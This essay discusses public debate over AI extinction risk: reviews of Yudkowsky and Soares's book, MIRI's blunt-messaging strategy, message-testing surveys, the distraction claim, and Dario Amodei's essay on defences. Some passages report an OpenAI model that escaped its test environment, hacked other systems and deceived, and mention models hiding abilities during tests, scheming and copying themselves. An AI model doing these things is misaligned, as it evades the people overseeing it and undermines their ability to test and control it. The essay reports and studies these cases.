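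Watkins's (2025) New Statesman review, *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, is mainly about Yudkowsky's life, his Harry Potter fan fiction and his grief for a dead brother. Watkins judged that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was "not a serious book" and mentioned its remedy only in an aside, saying that Yudkowsky had stopped talking about nuclear strikes on data centres. This is misleading, because he never proposed nuclear strikes and the book still proposes bombing data centres. Watkins also declined to say whether AI might kill everyone. Another reviewer, in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, considered that the only question that mattered.

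The Washington Post's review, which also ran in the Las Vegas Review-Journal as *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, called the book "less a manual than a polemic" and its instructions vague. The book's eight-chip limit is specific, but the criticism is fair if the reviewer wanted something an ordinary reader could do.

In *The end is nigh*, Ball (2025) discussed the remedy in only one of nine paragraphs. Ball thought the remedy could well start a nuclear war that would itself kill everyone, and doubted that China would accept an American attack on North Korea over AI research. Vice had made much the same objection to the op-ed. Ball also criticized the writing, comparing the parables that open each chapter to a school play about road safety.

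Transformer's *Book Review* has one of the fuller discussions of the remedy, at two of about 17 paragraphs. The reviewer accepted that a halt made sense given what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, but complained that they hardly explain why governments should choose these measures over others. The reviewer also found the prose "unbearably smug" and thought that, instead of talking about bombs, they should have pointed out that every treaty has an implicit threat of force behind it. Yudkowsky had already rejected that approach in 2023, arguing that it would be dishonest not to mention the force.

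Favourable reviewers did not necessarily say more about the treaty. Wood called the book important but described the treaty and the bombing in a few sentences. These are only a handful of reviews, but they suggest that critics may write mostly about the danger, the style or the author even when a book offers a detailed remedy.

### The argument for plain speech

MIRI's communications strategy, published in 2024, aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. MIRI thought that ordinary lobbying could not achieve this, because legislators build coalitions by trading concessions and would probably weaken a bill meant to keep humanity alive until it was ineffective. In MIRI's view, legislators would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children. MIRI also thought that audiences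 know when someone is manipulating them, and that plenty of other organisations were already being diplomatic, often while agreeing with MIRI in private. It accepted that it might lose invitations and credibility in the short term by being blunt.

Soares developed the argument in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, written shortly before the book came out, and in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page on the book's website. He uses "courage" to refer to what people say rather than their tone, and argues that someone who fears extinction should talk about extinction rather than job losses or terrorists with chatbots. Arc quotes his comparison with a car heading for a cliff, where people would shout at the driver to stop rather than propose a conversation about "gravity risk".

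He argues mainly that softened warnings make listeners doubt the speaker, that remedies for smaller problems don't fit this one, and that there is too little time to introduce people to superintelligence gradually.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander writes that MIRI and its more cautious allies each say what they honestly believe, and that each side "coincidentally" also thinks its own message is better public relations. Neither side is therefore a neutral judge of which message works better.

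### Whether softened warnings signal doubt

Soares thinks listeners notice embarrassment. He argues that if speakers treat their own fear as shameful, others will too, and that if they instead raise a worry they consider secondary, their arguments will sound slightly wrong. His main example is SB 1047, a California bill that roughly required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

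One of the drafters concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, but Soares thought politicians had never understood its purpose and had mistaken it for an attempt to protect established companies from competition. He suggests that proposing annual reports made it hard to believe that the bill's supporters really expected everyone to die.

He concedes that the veto fits both explanations. A simple answer to his question is that someone who puts the risk at 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, could sincerely propose annual reports as a first step. For that person, speaking plainly means saying 5%, because the argument is for saying what one believes, even when a more frightening message is available.

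Soares offers better evidence from private conversations and from the responses to his book. At one dinner, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official, but the most serious risk they raised was that AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, and that the process could start within three years. Before publication, Soares and Yudkowsky asked roughly seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.

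Soares acknowledges that most of the famous people they emailed without an introduction did not reply, and that most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. No one showed the same experts a milder book for comparison. AI had also become much more capable since the debate over SB 1047, so officials might have been readier to hear any serious warning. But the endorsements show that a writer can be blunt about extinction and still win respectable support.

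The most interesting endorsement is the qualified one from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre. He was sceptical that AI was on course to cause extinction, but thought the proposals for "global guardrails and risk mitigation" deserved serious consideration. MIRI's strategy assumes that people must accept the danger before they will accept a strong remedy. Shanahan doubted the danger but was at least willing to consider the remedy, although praising a book commits him to much less than voting for a treaty would.

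### Whether smaller remedies fit

The second step is convincing, though limited, because laws against deepfakes and most measures against bioterrorism would not stop a company from building superintelligence. Soares says friends in policy spent years campaigning on chatbots and bioterrorism without achieving anything that would prevent superintelligence from being built.

More modest remedies for the danger have some support. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, puts the chance of AI killing everyone at 2% or higher. He told Wood that he agreed with much of what Yudkowsky's followers want, including safety testing and international bodies that could pause AI. But he considered a halt now "way outside the Overton window", the range of policies that politicians treat as acceptable. He also wanted to weigh the risk against the diseases that AI might cure. Kraus similarly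 thinks that less drastic measures could be valuable, particularly if making a superintelligence pursue the goals people intend proves fairly easy.

Whether such measures would be enough depends on how AI develops. Collier, who also worries about superintelligence, argues in the review *More Was Possible* that the case for the treaty rests on specific beliefs. One is that AI will jump quickly from below human ability to far above it, which researchers call fast takeoff. If it does, people will get only one attempt at controlling a superintelligence, and what they learned from weaker systems won't help much. If progress is more continuous, they can learn from mistakes on weaker systems, so testing and monitoring could work.

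Collier complains that Yudkowsky and Soares give fast takeoff only two sentences in the introduction. Yudkowsky replied that his argument does not depend on fast takeoff, but Collier finds certain doom very hard to believe without such a sudden jump. A reader could therefore agree that superintelligence is very dangerous and still reasonably prefer a smaller remedy.

Someone could also be much less sure of the danger and still want the treaty. In the discussion of *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one participant granted that a person might see a 10% chance of ruin and think only a global moratorium could reduce it, but did not know anyone who held that view. Wood comes fairly close, since he would err on the side of caution if there were even the slimmest chance of total destruction.

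### Whether there is time

Finally, Soares doubts that campaigners have years to lead people from familiar problems to superintelligence. He points out that the heads of AI companies expect AI to outperform human researchers within one to four years, and that nobody knows them to be wrong.

Events since publication have supported his view of how fast AI would progress. At the start of the book's story, Sable is good enough at mathematics to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. A proof made with AI appeared in November 2026, 14 months after the book was published.

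But events have also supported one of Kraus's objections. In the story, Sable's makers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects AI of causing the plague. Kraus found it implausible that a world with such capable AI would be so unaware of the danger. In reality, some people became alarmed before any superintelligence existed. By the time of the proof, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and the companies were testing their models, though imperfectly.

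A shortage of time also makes a treaty harder to achieve, because rival powers would have to negotiate it quickly. MIRI's strategy partly allows for this with what it calls a less dramatic request. It asks governments and laboratories to build an "off-switch" now, meaning the controls over computing power and the procedures they would need to halt dangerous development later. *Pacing the Frontier* made a similar request in 2026 without mentioning extinction, so a blunt warning and a more diplomatic one can lead to much the same first step.

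Soares hoped that the book would have politicians, journalists and ordinary people taking extinction seriously by the end of 2025. The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys found that more Americans were aware of the danger in December 2025 than in spring 2024, although nobody knows how much of the rise was due to the book. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) was therefore too gloomy when it introduced a podcast episode in March 2026 with the claim that people had moved on and were using AI to plan their children's birthday parties.

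### Certainty and helplessness

Many critics objected more to the certainty than to the plain language. Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Kraus calls such confidence premature, because nobody knows how hard it is to control a superintelligence's goals, whether one with the wrong goals could defeat humanity, or what people will do before one exists. For example, cheaper AI systems might monitor a more capable one for signs of scheming, and better security might stop it from copying itself. Kraus still takes the danger seriously, since even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

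In his *Book Review*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who largely agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares, says he would add "probably" before "dies" in their title. The title would be just as plain and give sceptics less to attack, although the book might sell fewer copies. Soares acknowledges that perceived arrogance and overconfidence can cause a backlash. In Roniger's experiment, readers found the fearful article less credible than the hopeful one, which gives some reason for concern, but the experiment did not test the effect of certainty separately.

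MIRI's candour also has limits. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people should eventually build superintelligence, once they know how to do so safely. The writer in Arc says that they play this down in the book to build a coalition for a halt. A footnote in MIRI's strategy does say that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic. Wanting superintelligence later is consistent with opposing it now, but someone who joined the campaign because they disliked the whole idea might feel misled.

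Another objection, which applies even if the prediction is right, is that the book leaves readers feeling helpless. They read that humanity would stand no chance against a superintelligence, and that the way out is for rival powers to agree on an unprecedented ban. In the extended parallel process model, readers who doubt that a remedy will work try to reduce their fear instead of the danger. According to BJGP Life's article *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares address the strain of living with the threat by quoting C. S. Lewis's 1948 advice to let the atomic bomb find people "doing sensible and human things". This may comfort readers, but it doesn't give them a reason to believe the ban will work.

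*March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the book's website, tries to persuade readers that action can work. It cites the decisions to give up very large nuclear warheads and some of the most dangerous biological weapons. It also has a clever answer to the worry that one person can do nothing. The march will take place only if 100,000 people pledge to attend, so nobody risks turning up almost alone. By May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged, about 1% of the target. MIRI had said in 2024 that it was not investing in protests because they did not suit its strengths, and the result so far fits that judgement. But many readers may never have seen the page, or may live too far from Washington, so the low number is weak evidence that the book left readers feeling helpless.

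### The Harvard event

On 11 March 2026, Soares presented the book's argument at Harvard in a talk of about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

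In two surveys, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. Their median estimate, using the middle of each range, rose from 50% to 70%.

The rise in the median makes the change look larger than it was. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the people chose the same range both times. The median is the middle person's answer, so it can jump 20 points when fairly few people move from the 40–60% range to the next one. Still, 29 people raised their estimates and only six lowered them, a split that chance would rarely produce.

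The people in the survey had chosen to attend a talk with "everyone dies" in its title, so their answers can't show what the public thinks. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, compared with 70% in a national poll in July 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People who go to such a talk may also be unusually willing to be persuaded by it. Of those who completed the first survey, 40 had no matching response to the second, and people who disliked the talk may have left without answering it.

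Like the Observatory's test of news items, the survey had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of everything else that happened in that hour. Respondents may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even though they answered anonymously. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk, and nobody checked whether the new estimates lasted.

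The survey does show that a blunt warning, followed by questions, did not put off most of this audience. That counts against the idea that talk of extinction always repels people. To test whether plain speech works better than a softer message, the researchers would have had to assign people at random to hear Soares speak about either extinction or, say, bioterrorism. They would also have had to ask whether people supported a treaty. They did not ask this at Harvard, so someone who left convinced that AI would probably kill everyone might still have thought that a ban was hopeless.

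## Extinction or present harms: what message tests and experiments found

Soares wants people who fear extinction to talk about it, but nobody at the Harvard event compared his talk with a milder one. Other researchers came closer to such a comparison by asking Americans to choose between short warnings about extinction, jobs, children and other subjects, and extinction came last. Some critics go further and argue that talk of extinction does harm by drawing attention away from damage AI already causes. This distraction claim is a separate dispute, because a warning could fail to persuade people without distracting them, or could distract them because it is gripping.

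### Eighteen messages

Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation and three colleagues ran the test for their 2025 paper *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, in which they doubted whether direct talk of extinction could build a civil society movement. They take the danger seriously. They write that early warnings moved them to act, and they want to know why most people haven't done the same.

On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans took an online survey meant to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. It tested 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which was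 the least.

Pollsters call this technique maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Suppose that one question shows these four invented messages:

- A: AI could take your job.
- B: A chatbot could harm your child.
- C: AI could help terrorists build a weapon.
- D: AI could wipe out humanity.

When someone picks A as the most compelling of four messages and D as the least, those choices settle five of the six possible comparisons. A beats B, C and D, and B and C both beat D, which leaves only the order of B and C unknown. Over 15 questions, each message comes up three or four times per person, or about 3,500 times in the whole survey. One simple score for a message is the share of times people picked it as best minus the share of times they picked it as worst. The forced choice also prevents people from calling everything very important, as they often do on rating scales.

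Jobs had the highest average score, followed by children, where all three messages did about equally well. Weapons scored in the middle. People tended to pick the other three themes as least persuasive, and existential risk scored lowest. One message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health. Without it, that theme would have scored about zero.

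Existential risk ranked last or second-last of the six themes in most demographic groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract describes it as the lowest theme "across all demographics". The 18-to-24 group probably contained only about a hundred people, so its result is imprecise.

### Last place in a ranking

MaxDiff scores are relative. Respondents pick one best and one worst message in each question, so the scores always balance out around zero, and some theme has to come last even if all six are excellent.

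This survey had no comparison group that read no message, so its ranking cannot show whether the extinction message helped or hurt. Suppose that 10 people in 100 would sign a petition without reading anything, 20 would sign after reading a message about jobs, and 16 would sign after reading one about extinction. If people judge their own reactions accurately, they will rank the jobs message first and the extinction message last, even though the extinction message raised the number of signatures by more than half. They would give the same ranking if the extinction message had reduced signatures from 10 to 5.

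Other evidence suggests that messages about catastrophe do move some people. In Roniger's controlled experiment at Oxford, the fearful article raised support for a pause more than the other articles did. In a pilot study that Noah Wilson described on the EA Forum, people read a three-minute explainer on superintelligence. Afterwards 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% said they were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. These percentages are probably too high, because asking people how much they have changed invites them to give the answer the researcher wants. Still, a one-line message has to rely on what readers already believe, and they already understand how people lose jobs. An explainer has room to describe how AI could cause a catastrophe.

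The respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, and none of them actually signed anything. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups suggest caution even about jobs, the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and many thought it was their own responsibility to retrain. A warning about jobs may therefore need to include a political remedy as much as a warning about extinction does, because readers otherwise turn to individual remedies such as retraining.

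Many people worry about losing control of AI, despite the last-place result. The paper cites polls in which about 60% of people said they were concerned about this, close to the 57% who were concerned about jobs in the Seismic Foundation's survey of five countries in June 2025. But people who say they are concerned about something when a pollster mentions it may still do nothing about it. In the Seismic survey, AI ranked below war, climate change, unemployment and mental health as a problem.

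### Three psychological explanations

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why warnings of extinction fail: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred all three from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence for AI. Readers can still check the reasons against the study's own results.

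The death-based explanation relies on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death cause anxiety and lead people to defend their existing view of the world. If this were the main obstacle, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have done about as badly as those about extinction, but they did better. The paper also shows that Google searches about AI and suicide rose sharply after news of teenagers' deaths, while searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low. A defender of the theory could answer that a stranger's death doesn't remind people of their own, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals containing the word "death" worked about as well as others. People also hardly avoided Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026.

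The second proposed reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. If the first square of a chessboard holds one grain and each later square holds twice as many as the one before, the tenth holds only 512 grains, but the 64th holds more than nine quintillion. A reader who underestimates this kind of growth will find it hard to believe a scenario in which AI improves itself and soon surpasses everyone. This may well be why some people dismiss short timelines, but it doesn't explain the ranking, because much of the worry about jobs also depends on a forecast of how fast AI will improve. Jobs came first even though American unemployment was only 4.2% when the paper was written.

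The third reason, which psychologists call the self-reference effect, fits the results best. People engage more easily with information they can relate to themselves, and most people have a job or know a child. But the fit is imperfect. People over 65 with adult children responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs, although many of them must have retired. People without children ranked the messages about children second. Both groups may have responded to dangers that are easy to imagine, whether or not they faced those dangers themselves.

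If a danger has to be personal, a warning about extinction has to explain what would happen to the reader, but if the danger only has to be easy to imagine, a good example might be enough.

### From everyday problems to a real incident

The focus groups that Engagious ran in July and August 2026 provide some evidence that an example can be enough. The company tested scripts on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. These were dial tests, in which participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they are reacting. The script that worked in all four groups had this order:

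1. **Current problems:** jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. **A real incident:** the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, hacked other systems, including Hugging Face, and engaged in deception.
3. **Future dangers:** people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and AI becoming a threat on its own.
4. **Specific rules:** tests by the Department of Energy, compulsory reporting of incidents, a "kill switch", tighter export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass AI safety laws, and more say for citizens over data centres.

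In the second script, the incident replaced the company heads' warnings, and Engagious credits it with making catastrophe plausible to participants. Engagious had expected that a speaker would need to start with current problems to be credible on catastrophe, but not that the speaker would also need a real event.

The second script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious thinks this gave them a familiar reference point. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such films make an AI takeover seem like a job for superheroes. Because the admission and the incident were in the same script, the groups can't show how much each contributed. Engagious reports no test of a script that began with catastrophe, so the evidence shows that this order worked, but not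 that it worked better than another.

In the first round, participants supported all six rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Voters evidently don't need to understand the danger of extinction to support these rules, whereas MIRI's strategy assumes that legislators must understand it before they will pass strong enough laws. Each rule has another justification, such as electricity bills for data centres or competition with China for chips. A worldwide halt to the most advanced AI wasn't among the six, and it would be much harder to justify to someone who isn't worried about catastrophe.

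In the groups, some conservative men worried that if the United States restrained itself, nothing would restrain China, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or the government would enforce them badly. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. She doubted that the remedy would work, which fear appeal research calls doubting response efficacy, even though the remedy was specific.

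The failure of one argument supports the self-reference effect. Participants were not persuaded that AI makes people dumber, because those who used it didn't think it was making them dumber, although they did worry about children. Engagious replaced this argument with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better.

The Seismic Foundation's survey and these focus groups both support starting with present problems, but they lead to different advice about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues would build a public movement around jobs and children, and hope that the resulting laws also reduce the risk of extinction. They point out that pressure over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers. They admit that it could also lead only to age limits and content warnings.

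Soares has good reason to worry about that route. An auditor who checks how a chatbot talks to a lonely teenager may not be able to check whether a model hides its abilities during tests. Engagious's script avoids some of the problem by naming the larger danger before it gets to the rules. But the script takes time to tell, and a campaigner with only one sentence on a petition still has to choose which danger to name.

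### The distraction claim

Engagious treats present harms as a way to start a conversation about catastrophe. Critics who call talk of catastrophe a distraction think the two topics compete. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. Hanna and Bender, in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, wanted research and policy to stay focused on preventing people from using the technology to hurt others. A committee of the British House of Lords was more moderate. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyber attacks, but it did not rule out a catastrophe.

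The claim appeared again in September 2026, the week after Coxon's resignation. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". Lennard's argument doesn't depend on whether the company heads believe what they say. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres was growing across party lines and some schools were banning AI from classrooms.

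Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepts that Coxon was sincere. Ball cites the science policy researcher Jack Stilgoe, who argued that claims about extinction may, intentionally or not, create a smokescreen for dangers such as fraud, deepfakes and the generation of child abuse images. Ball wants urgent legislation against such dangers.

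Ball also objects that these stories put responsibility in the wrong place, citing the same incident that persuaded Engagious's participants. News reports said the model had "gone rogue", but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had run the test without its normal safeguards against hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. In her view, the people in charge could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention. Ball blames the company, while the script presents the model's behaviour as a sign of worse to come. Both could be right, since carelessness at a company is one of the likelier ways a dangerous system could get loose. But a reader who blames OpenAI will want liability and security standards, and may see less need to slow down AI development in general.

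In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) argues that a decade of warnings that AI might kill everyone has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time they hear one. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru said that company heads advertise their systems as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves, so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it.

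*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks claims like these into steps. A critic has to show that the supposed effect exists, that talk of existential risk causes it, and that it takes attention away from present harms. Marcus's claim is doubtful at the second step, because the release of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the warnings. It impressed investors and frightened other people. Lennard herself noted that AI shares fell during the September alarm, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every warning attracts more money, although venture capitalists may behave differently from share traders.

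Gebru's claim is more plausible when a warning contains no remedy. The one-sentence statement of 2023 contained none, and reporters added proposals from Altman, whose company the rules would govern. The pause letter was less open to Gebru's criticism because its signatories asked for a regulator, outside audits and legal liability, and Gebru accuses the companies of avoiding liability. Warnings about extinction can therefore help companies escape oversight or support more of it, depending on what the writer asks for.

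Lennard's examples also count against the strongest version of the claim. By September 2026, the public had been hearing warnings about extinction for more than three years, but according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the backlash against AI until then had mostly been about lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres. The warnings evidently did not prevent this backlash, though it might have been stronger without them.

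### Three experiments with headlines

The part of the claim about readers is easier to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They preregistered their hypotheses, meaning they recorded them before collecting the data. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 there and 1,500 in Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States.

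One group of participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, a second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of The New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. If the distraction claim is right about readers, those who saw extinction headlines should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the ratings.

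| Rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not measured | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12, unclear |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36, unclear | +0.07, unclear |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, unclear |

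"Unclear" means that the change could easily be due to chance once the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. They preregistered 69, so a few false positives would have been likely without the correction.

Headlines about extinction made people more worried about extinction but did not reliably make them less worried about anything else. In the first experiment, the headlines also raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm. Readers may have concluded that if AI is powerful enough to be dangerous in one way, it may be dangerous in others.

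The only result that supports the distraction claim is from the second experiment, a drop of 0.42 points on a ten-point scale in how much people thought immediate harms would matter if they happened, though they rated those harms as somewhat more likely. Hoes and Gilardi ran the third experiment partly to check such results, and the drop did not reappear. Judging from the reported significance level, the third experiment makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. A simple average of the two experiments is still a fall of about 0.15 points, so a slight distraction remains possible, but a large one does not look likely.

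In every group of the third experiment, participants also considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and thought the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising given that existential harms include human extinction. Participants may have found extinction too unlikely to take the question seriously, or they may use the top of a scale for anything very bad.

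On the rating scales, participants could give both extinction and job losses a nine without deciding which deserved more of their time. MaxDiff has the opposite limitation, since it forces people to choose even when they would support both causes. The distraction claim is about scarce attention, so a better test would give participants a fixed budget, such as ten dollars to divide between charities working on different harms, and compare those who had read about extinction with those who had not.

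The paper's title is more definite than these results justify. In University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was more careful, saying only that debate about distant dangers need not make people less alert to current ones. Participants also read only five headlines, in one sitting, in 2024. Weeks of coverage like that of September 2026 might have a different effect.

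### Newspaper space and legislators' time

Even a perfect experiment on readers would miss much of what worries the critics. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that stories of an imminent AI takeover divert both regulators and the public from the concentration of economic and computing power in a few companies. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, takes Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but considers the effects on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question.

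In the 27-country newspaper count, existential risk came so far behind societal harms that it clearly hadn't crowded them out of the news by October 2024. But the count ends long before Coxon's resignation, and since then an editor may well have dropped a story about deepfakes to make room for another about extinction.

Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has set the terms of the debate, and that journalists defer to AI developers on questions outside the developers' expertise. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that a risk of extinction above 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only "Wow. Oh my god." Counting articles would miss this problem. Readers could be just as concerned about job losses as before and still get their ideas about what to do about AI from the companies.

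Legislators are harder to study. *Big bang, low bar* notes that extinction came up in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament in 2023. An hour that a committee spends on extinction can't go to another subject, but that subject might have been farm subsidies instead of deepfakes. Some measures also address both extinction and present harms. A law that makes companies liable for harm can cover both a chatbot that encourages suicide and a model that hacks another company. The effect on funding is also hard to study, because donors who support safety research out of fear of extinction wouldn't necessarily have paid for research on bias.

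Researchers could count the hearings, bills and enforcement actions on each kind of harm before and after September 2026. If the counts for fraud and deepfakes fell while the count for extinction rose, and nothing else explained the change, the critics would have the evidence they now lack. If both rose, the warnings might have helped legislators take AI more seriously in general.

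## Dario Amodei's essays: a defence for every danger

Critics who call talk of extinction a distraction are especially suspicious when it comes from the head of an AI company. Dario Amodei is an obvious target because he runs Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. But he has written much more about remedies than was in the one-sentence statement he signed in 2023. *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words that he published in January 2026, follows nearly every danger with a section headed "Defenses".

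Amodei asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel prizewinner, appear somewhere in the world around 2027. He calls them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks AI could amount to one within a few years. The geniuses could pursue goals of their own, help terrorists kill on a huge scale, help a government or a company seize power, or cause mass unemployment. His fifth danger is a catch-all for the side effects of very fast progress, such as people losing their sense of purpose. It is the only one without a "Defenses" section, and he offers only the hope that trustworthy AI will help with it.

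### Three rules of tone

Before describing the dangers, Amodei sets out three rules for discussing them. The first is to avoid doomerism, meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI. He says that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people got the most attention, put others off with their language, and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable. By 2026 politicians were thinking mainly about AI's opportunities, although the danger was closer than before.

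Amodei's second rule is to acknowledge uncertainty. He writes that nothing in the essay "is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood", and that AI may advance much more slowly than he expects.

His third rule, to intervene "as surgically as possible", concerns remedies more than tone. Laws can destroy economic value and bind people who doubt the danger, and he grants that those people may be right. He therefore wants limited laws now and stronger ones only if better evidence of danger appears.

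Amodei says his account of the backlash is an impression, and Zvi Mowshowitz rejects it in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. Mowshowitz blames a coordinated effort by people with money and power at stake. He also blames the passage of time, because many people took the lack of a disaster as proof that the warnings had been overblown. He finds it odd that Amodei complains that others sound like science fiction when his own essay opens with a scene from the film *Contact*. Neither writer has much evidence about the cause. The laughter at the White House over Yudkowsky's op-ed fits Amodei's account, but the pause letter was politely worded and didn't lead to a pause either.

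### Biological weapons, from threat to defence

The section on biological weapons shows how Amodei pairs a danger with its defences. He argues that people have been fairly safe from man-made plagues because the few who could release one have rarely wanted to. Someone with the skill is probably a highly trained biologist with a career to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the training and discipline. The cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons and failed.

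A capable AI could remove this protection by guiding an average person through the work over weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI models might already double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. Amodei doesn't give the chance without AI, so readers can't tell whether the increased chance is large.

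Amodei then answers sceptics. He takes most seriously the objection that people who could carry out such an attack may not bother, because it takes patience, may infect the attacker and doesn't suit the fantasies of most violent people. He accepts much of this and would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes possible, but he points out that it need happen only once. To use a made-up figure, a 3% chance each year would mean about a 26% chance of at least one attack over ten years.

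An attack that killed millions would be a catastrophe, but probably not an existential one. Amodei also describes mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, which could be an existential danger. Ordinary organisms might be unable to break down mirror life, so in the worst case it could crowd out all other life. He stresses that this is uncertain and would take far more capable AI than existed when he wrote.

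He proposes three kinds of defence:

- **Safeguards by AI companies.** Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with such weapons. Because people can trick any model into ignoring its training, the company also runs a classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks dangerous answers. In some models the classifiers account for nearly 5% of the cost of answering users.
- **Laws.** Governments should first require companies to be open about risks and safeguards, and then pass narrower rules as the danger becomes clearer. Amodei thinks the time for a law aimed at biological weapons may be near, and that even rival countries might agree on this subject.
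- **Protection against the attack itself.** This includes early detection, air purification, protective equipment and faster vaccines.

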